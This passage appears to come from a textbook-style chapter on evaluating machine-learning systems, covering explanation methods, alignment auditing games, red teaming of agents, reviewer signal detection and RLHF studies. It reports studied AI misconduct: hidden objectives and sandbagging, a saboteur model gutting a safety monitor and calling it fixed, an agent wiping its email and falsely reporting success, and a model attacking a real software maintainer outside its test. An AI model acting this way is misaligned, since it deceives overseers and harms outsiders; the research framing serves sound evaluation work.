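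Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all of these in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They built faulty networks by adding a false signal (a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the class trained with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved.

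When the researchers examined images with the tag, the heatmaps of faulty networks highlighted it, but the heatmaps of sound networks often did too, although those networks ignored the tag. Neither heatmaps nor concept tests reliably detected the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. A reviewer who has never heard of the signal may look only at images without it, and on those images none of the methods reliably separated faulty networks from sound ones.

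The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants got an explicit warning about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
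|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to a neutral 3. People who saw influential training examples also gave the sound model a 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but do not reliably reveal an unknown one. For instance, a radiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on chest drains could run a concept test for drains. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' pneumothorax study, the suspicion came from reading the errors.

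Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to classify simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to judge from an explanation whether the network was faulty, and tested it on networks it had not seen, where guessing would have been right half the time. For flat shapes with a small square as the planted signal, the classifier was right 80% of the time with heatmaps, 89% with influential training examples and 72% with concepts. For pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time with heatmaps, even on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. The researchers themselves could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

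Explanations therefore contain information about false signals that people overlook. But the classifier learned from 140 networks labeled as faulty or not, and every faulty network in a given test had the same false signal. A reviewer usually has one network and no such labels. The study also had no human participants, so it does not contradict Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people fail to notice unknown signals.

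### Data scientists and rearranged charts

Readable charts help only if people question them. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists examining a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model, and five had SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

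The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, so the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

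Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for deployment as the first group did. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness highly. Only about 2% could accurately describe the score axis on charts of a single input, the kind a doctor would check for the asthma pattern.

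Some results were better. People who had the additive model read their charts more accurately than people who had SHAP, and rearranged charts made them more sceptical of the model. Participants with more experience in machine learning gave lower ratings for readiness. The survey took about 44 minutes and did not let people explore the data themselves, so a real review team might do better, especially if it included someone who knew the subject, like the doctors the pneumonia researchers could ask.

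### Searching for a hidden objective

A large language model has billions of internal numbers and no readable list of what it has learned. Researchers use auditing games to test whether people can discover what such a model has learned. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this sort in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers), then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from that work makes the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. The model had been trained to keep the secret in its replies, but it might still reveal it in a message it wrote as the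 user. The game shows that investigators can find a hidden objective, but with only four teams and one model, it gives little idea of how often they would.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder search, a game in which one team examined ten models. Some were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' outputs was not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging. Some methods that examine a model's internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew the answer. They therefore treat the results as weak evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

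People cannot replay a game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoided this problem by using AI agents as investigators, and the agents uncovered a model's hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

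With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another language model write many different passages for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

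One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. In a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it revealed features related to AI governance, and the agent found the bias in eight of 16 attempts instead of one. Another model wrote programs that passed tests only because it had copied the expected answers into them. The tool revealed features related to programming competitions, but the agent, like the data scientists who saw the spike at age 38, did not follow up on the evidence. It kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

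In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. In one conversation, a model was assigned to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed.

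The automated auditor's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but averaging those scores with many others hid them, just as a clinic's overall accuracy can hide errors on relatives' messages. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The saboteurs were fairly easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

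In all these games, researchers had planted the behaviour, which may have made it easier to find than behaviour that emerges by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied accidental behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, the language model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The original names of two of the code's inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently caused the mistake, because Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

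The researchers collected many experiments like this and asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They gave it three tools that read a model's internals, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites this result and calls designing more useful tools an open challenge.

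A reviewer who can run the model can measure the effect of a change instead of predicting it. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations make such changes and measure the results for only about one or two dollars each. At the clinics, a nurse could take the message about the bumped head, replace the blood thinner with a vitamin pill and run the model again. If the model's probability for "urgent" stayed the same, the nurse would know that the blood thinner hadn't affected it.

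## Searching for failures the test data do not contain

Error analysis can find only failures that occur in the test data. Suppose none of the clinics' 10,000 test messages came from a patient who joked about a serious symptom. After release, a man writes that one side of his face has gone droopy and that he must have slept on it funny. He may be having a stroke, but the model marks his message routine with 99% confidence. To find this failure before release, somebody would have had to think of such a message, write it and run the model on it.

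### Paying people to find confident errors

An unknown unknown is a case that a system gets wrong with high confidence and that nobody thought to test. Reviewers miss these cases when they check only low-confidence answers. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a process like this for labelling photos of cats.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studies classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. Suppose the rate is one in 1,000, and a classifier is wrong on 5% of both hateful and harmless pages. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 will contain hate speech, and the classifier will pass one of them as harmless. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier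 had flagged. Without such a review, the firm would probably never hear about the missed page, whereas a credit card company learns of missed fraud when customers complain.

The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that trusted judges confirmed the classifier had gotten wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer and reached 50 cents only when that confidence was close to 100%.

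The researchers needed several tries to make this work. At first, workers waited a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer at once. Workers then sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are much easier to find than hate speech it has passed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers finally split the job into two tasks, one of which accepted only offensive pages that the classifier had passed.

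They compared the results with a common way of checking a classifier, which is to divide its confidence scores into equal bands and draw the same number of pages at random from each. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more low-confidence cases. For hate speech, 9% of the pages in the sample were errors, compared with 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, it was 16% of the sample and about 25% of the workers' pages. The errors the workers found were also worse. In a quarter of them, the classifier had passed the page with 100% confidence, while in most of the sample's errors its score was close to the cutoff.

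Workers could see the classifier's answer before they decided whether to submit a page, so the 27% is a share of the pages they submitted, not of all the pages they looked at. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method finds more errors per hour, but it does show that they find different ones. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the workers' finds, and it learned to tell the misses from the false alarms fairly well, which suggests that the finds shared patterns and were not just oddities. But the new model did badly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the sample did badly on the workers' finds.

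In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a 2019 follow-up, workers see a simple rule that approximates how the model reaches its confident answers and try to find a case that contradicts it. At the clinics, the rule might be that the model marks cheerful messages as routine, and a nurse who read it might well think of the man with the droopy face. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding photographs that image classifiers got wrong.

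### Testing one ability at a time

People who are free to search anywhere may all search in the same places. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a more systematic method adapted from software testing. The tester draws a grid. Each row is an ability the system needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test. The researchers tried it on commercial models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The examples below give the results for Google's model in 2019.

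A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with obvious answers. To test negation, the researchers wrote a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, which produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food". With ten choices for each gap, a template yields 1,000 sentences. The model should have labelled every sentence negative, but it got 76.4% of them wrong.

An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the model's answer. One such test took real tweets to airlines and replaced one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada. The model failed on a tweet if the label changed and the label's probability moved by more than 0.1. It failed on 20.8% of the tweets.

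In a directional test, a change to the input should move the model's answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. When the researchers added an insult such as "You are lame" to the tweets, the model's positivity rating rose by more than 0.1 for 34.6% of them.

Invariance and directional tests don't require labelled data. Without knowing which messages are urgent, a nurse at the clinics could add "and now I can't feel my left arm" to thousands of them and look for any that the model then rates as less likely to be urgent than before.

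The tests also exposed failures that had not shown up on ordinary test data. Two research models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences in the ordinary data that contained a negation, yet both failed simple negation tests. Another model answered questions about short passages. When a passage stated that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not a doctor and the man was, it named the woman 3.2% of the time.

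Passing a test shows much less than failing one. The commercial models correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that these models are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

To find out whether CheckList helps people who already test carefully, the researchers spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial models. The team already had its own tests for negation and years of bug reports from customers, but it still thought of about 30 new tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

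The researchers also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Six had no guidance, six had a list of abilities to test, and six had the list and a tool for filling in templates. The table shows the averages per person. The last column is the number of tests that revealed a bug the participant thought worth investigating and fixing.

| Guidance | Tests written | Cases per test | Abilities tested | Tests that revealed such a bug |
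|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which takes almost no effort to hand out. The groups were small and participants rated the severity of the failures they had found themselves, but a person who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings.

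### Writing tests with a language model

CheckList relies on people to think of the cases. In 2022, Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person's feedback guides the next proposals. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) applied the idea to images, and users found significantly more failures with the adaptive help than without it.

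The person's main contribution is to decide what is worth testing. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) presents a version of AdaTest that displays the tests as a tree of topics. In one example, a person testing a model that rates tone had created a topic for professions and, within it, one for sanitation work. The model failed four of the six tests there because it treated some of these jobs as negative. The tester had suspected that the job might matter, and a language model can then produce a hundred more sentences about refuse collectors in seconds. The tool also lets testers answer "not sure", which is useful when the right output is debatable.

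*AutoTestForge* (2025), a framework for automatically testing language-processing models, draws on both CheckList and AdaTest. Agents need a different kind of test because they act over many steps, and testing them on a single sentence can't show what they will do. The tester has to supply an environment, such as files, websites and replies from other people.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) use a second model to search for such failures. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), they wrote scenario descriptions, and an auditor model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated everything the tested model encountered. The auditor occasionally returned to an earlier point and tried another approach, for example when the tested model had noticed a mistake in the simulation.

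### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail before release. A red team can include the developer's own staff, outside specialists or members of the public. Its instructions may be narrow, such as finding offensive pages that a classifier fails to flag, or as open as "break it". Narrow instructions make results easier to compare, but the team may miss the worst failure if it lies outside them.

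In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty volunteer AI researchers very open instructions and two weeks to try to make six AI agents misbehave. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner and its own isolated virtual machine. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, and could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

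The researchers published eleven case studies of failures. For each, they recorded what they wanted to find out, what they did and what happened, and included logs of the conversations. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, wasted computing resources, accepted false identities and passed unsafe practices to one another. In one case, an agent grew suspicious of a tester's request to arrange a meeting with its owner and refused, but still disclosed the owner's private email address.

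In another case, a tester gave an agent called Ash a secret by email and later wanted the message deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After the tester had pressed for a while, Ash offered to reset the whole email account and asked the tester, rather than its owner, to confirm. It then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner, who had to reinstall everything, found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Agents in several other cases also reported success when the task had failed, so a reviewer who read only their reports would have missed these failures.

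The paper also describes some attacks that failed, such as attempts to get agents to help forge an email or tamper with data, which the agents refused. But Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often attacks succeed, because a single example proves that a weakness exists. Their evidence can't show whether Ash would wipe its email in one such conversation out of two or one out of 200. It also can't show whether Claude or Kimi is safer, because the agents had different owners and the testers did not run the same tests on each. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people prompted most of the agents' actions, so the study reveals little about what agents do on their own.

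Other projects score their findings. Participants in the CheckList study rated bugs from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (so bad that no model with it should be in use). AISI's researchers score simulated runs by how far the model goes, on a five-stage scale from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Such a scale distinguishes a model that only investigates a forbidden target from one that attacks it.

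### Why a count of failures measures effort

The number of failures a red team reports depends on how many attempts it makes as well as on how many failures the system has. If each attempt has a probability p of exposing a particular failure, then n independent attempts expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the clinics' software has ten failures and a rival product has five, and p is 1% for each. Fifty attempts on the clinics' software would find about four failures on average, and 300 attempts on the rival would find nearly all five. The rival's red team would typically report more failures even though the rival has half as many.

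Skill, like extra attempts, uncovers more failures. In the CheckList study, everybody had two hours with the same model, and people given the list and templates found almost three times as many serious bugs as people without guidance. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a model whose developers had used AdaTest on it until they struggled to produce more failures. With a new tool, the researchers quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept the developers had worked on.

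Anthropic's count of its own incidents grew in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, so the count rose although the models' behaviour had not changed.

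The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first count, because the second search was more than 3,000 times as large. But many of the added transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity, so they were less likely to contain such an incident.

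Developers can compare two versions of a system more fairly by giving both the same tests and the same number of attempts. The failures found in an open-ended search are still useful as a list of things to fix. A short list is hard to interpret without knowing how long the team searched and what it tried.

### Replaying a failure with one fact changed

A red team's report shows that a failure happened, but often not why. Ash may have wiped its email because it had no tool for deleting one message, because the tester kept pressing, or because it treated the tester's approval as the owner's. To find out, a reviewer can restore the situation just before the failure, change one fact and run the agent again. If Ash is given a deletion tool and removes only the one message, the missing tool was the likely cause. The nurse who replaces a blood thinner with a vitamin pill is running the same kind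 of test, changing one fact in a single message.

A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the reviewer must run both the original situation and the changed version many times. If the model wipes an account in only six of 20 reruns of the original, one harmless run after the change is weak evidence that the change had any effect.

AISI used replay to investigate an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and some safety filters off. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project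 and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem by noticing unusual data transfers out of the research systems. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation for the attack was that the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by correcting the mistake. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. They produced a summary from just before the model submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces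 of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Correcting the mistake about the maintainer did not stop the attacks, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation.

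Järviniemi and colleagues suspect what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for a cause in training is indirect, because they did not have the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

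The replays also show that asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict its behavior. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

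To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in between 0.3% and 8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did, but their written reasoning suggests that they held back for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. However, newer Anthropic models also often suspected that their conduct was being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion.

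## How well people recognise a bad output

Finding a bad output helps only if the person who sees it recognises it as bad. Suppose the clinics' software also drafts replies to patients, and a nurse reads a sample of drafts before release. She accepts each draft or flags it as bad, with no correct replies to compare them with, and the clinics want to know how often she will be wrong.

### The reviewer as a detector

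Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals, such as a shadow on an X-ray. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend it for studying people who check AI outputs for errors. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell bad outputs from good ones and how much evidence that person wants before flagging an output as bad.

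Flagging a bad draft is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and flagging a good draft is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each draft arouses some level of suspicion in the nurse. Bad drafts arouse more on average, but some of them read well and some good ones look odd, so the levels for good and bad drafts overlap. In the standard model, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of draft, and both curves have the same width.

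If suspicion is measured in standard deviations and good drafts average zero, the average for bad drafts is the nurse's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.) The nurse flags every draft that arouses more suspicion than her threshold. Her record is enough to calculate d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

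Here z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A nurse who flags 84% of bad drafts and 16% of good ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A colleague who flags 46% of bad drafts and 1.8% of good ones also has a d′ of 2, even though she misses more than half of the bad drafts. Her threshold is higher, meaning she wants more evidence before she flags a draft. More time or better information might raise her d′, while a new instruction might change only her threshold.

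### The best threshold when failures are rare

With a d′ of 2, a suspicion level of 1 is equally common among good and bad drafts. If half of all drafts are bad, a draft at that level is as likely to be bad as good, so a threshold of 1 gives the fewest mistakes. If only 10% are bad, there are nine good drafts for every bad one at level 1, so the nurse should accept drafts at that level to be right as often as possible. She should flag a draft only if its level is at least nine times as common among bad drafts as among good ones, which means a threshold of 2.1.

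The general formula for the best threshold is:

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

In this formula, p is the proportion of drafts that are bad. The table gives the results for a d′ of 2 when both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

| Prevalence of bad drafts | Best threshold | Bad drafts missed | Good drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
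| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The nurse is equally good at telling good drafts from bad in all three rows. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 drafts contain ten bad ones, and she catches about one of them. She makes 9.5 mistakes on average, hardly fewer than the ten made by someone who accepts every draft unread. Even a nurse with a d′ of 3 would miss about half of the bad drafts. A reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will therefore let many rare failures through, and will be right to do so if only the number of mistakes matters.

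Accuracy is seldom all that matters. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence falls from 3.3 to 2.1, and the nurse misses 56% of bad drafts instead of 90%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 1, and she misses 16%. In every 1,000 drafts, she then flags about 157 good ones to catch eight bad ones. The clinics have to decide whether this is worth the extra work and tell her, because she can't tell from the drafts how bad a miss is.

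### Students, app users and blood cells

Real reviewers show the prevalence effect too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts, which are cancerous, and other cells. Three specialists supplied the correct labels. The students practised with feedback, then worked without it, and they knew what share of each block of images were blasts. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

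Many projects try to correct such mistakes by asking several people and taking a majority vote. Epping and colleagues simulated this by drawing seven students' answers for each image. The majority vote missed fewer blasts than individual students did when blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the images, but it missed more when they made up 10%.

Suppose each person has the same chance p of recognising a blast, independently of the others. The majority of three voters is right if at least two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 87% with seven. But if p is below 50%, each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At 48.9%, the students' average, the majority would be right 48.4% of the time with three voters and 47.6% with seven. Voting cancels mistakes when people make different ones, but these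 students tended to make the same ones because they shared a high threshold.

Since the students knew that blasts were rare, a high threshold may have been a sensible way to be accurate. Epping and colleagues, following earlier research, call the effect a cognitive bias. Either way, the students missed blasts, and hiring more reviewers like them won't help.

They then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for small prizes. The 290 participants labelled images of cells, 20% of which were blasts. A third of the images they saw came with feedback on the right answer. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

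Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms for both individuals and groups of nine, although the share of blasts among the other images had not changed. Probability ratings made no large difference to individuals, but they helped groups whose feedback images included few blasts. Averaging nine ratings led to far fewer missed blasts than taking a vote of nine yes-or-no answers, probably because a rating of 40% records doubt that is lost in a "no".

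The researchers also tried to correct the ratings afterwards. Their recalibration formula turns a rating r into an adjusted rating f:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(r/(1 − r)) + β

A computer chooses α and β so that the adjusted ratings fit the known answers for the feedback images. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, the odds triple, so a rating of 40% becomes 67% and a rating of 10% becomes 25%. The researchers adjusted each person's ratings separately, then averaged nine people's adjusted ratings and adjusted the average. The table shows results for participants for whom 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, with a rating above 50% counted as "blast".

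| Whose judgement | Blasts missed | Other cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | About 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average recalibrated | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made misses more common because someone who can barely tell the cells apart should rate most of them near 20%, which counts as "not a blast". Averaging nine cautious ratings gives another cautious rating, even though nine people together know more than any one of them. Among images with an average rating between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were in fact blasts. The last adjustment pushed many of these above 50%. The group had already ranked the images well, and a lower cutoff on the same averages would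 have caught the same blasts.

The clinics could do the same by asking several nurses for probabilities, mixing in drafts that specialists have already judged, and using those drafts to choose the cutoff. Epping and colleagues advise keeping the feedback cases separate from a second set with a realistic share of bad cases. A nurse who has just seen many planted failures may flag drafts more readily than usual, so her hit rate on the planted failures would poorly predict her hit rate on ordinary work.

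The experiment covered one task with two possible answers, and its rare cases made up 20% of the images. It can't show that the same method would reduce misses to 9% when one draft in 100 is bad. Drafts can also be bad in more ways than blood cells can, and reviewers would need many more known failures to set a reliable cutoff.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers often train language models on people's judgements, so those judgements can affect the outputs being reviewed, whereas they don't affect how a blood cell looks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve confident answers, training can reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Bad outputs then look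 more like good ones, which lowers the reviewer's d′, and changing the threshold can't restore it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged the outputs of two small models of the time, before and after RLHF. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding challenges from the APPS dataset. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and did not say whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

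RLHF barely increased the number of answers the models got right, but people approved their wrong answers more often. On QuALITY, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. Approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the task-specific reward model, readers' judgements after RLHF were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

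The evaluators' effort did not drop. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which some wrong programs passed. In one example, the new program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the old one passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

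Later work raised serious doubts about the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the code cut the QuALITY passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could not check answers against them, and the language model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. In their rerun of the original training, the language model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

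Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages made a large difference. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the coding model. About a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of their critique, describes this as unlikely to explain most of the programming result.

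In that version, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, because a person in a hurry can't check a long article either. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

The critique makes the study weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The human results still stand, because people did approve those wrong answers more often, whatever had produced them. The programming result also has an explanation that doesn't depend on the bugs. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that evaluators usually wrote a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. If reviewers always make the same few checks, the model can fail everywhere else without them noticing.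 When the researchers instead rewarded fully correct answers, the model misled people far less often.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and statements that were true but misleading. A team that collected only satisfaction scores before release would have seen the improvement but not these problems.

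### When reviewers disagree

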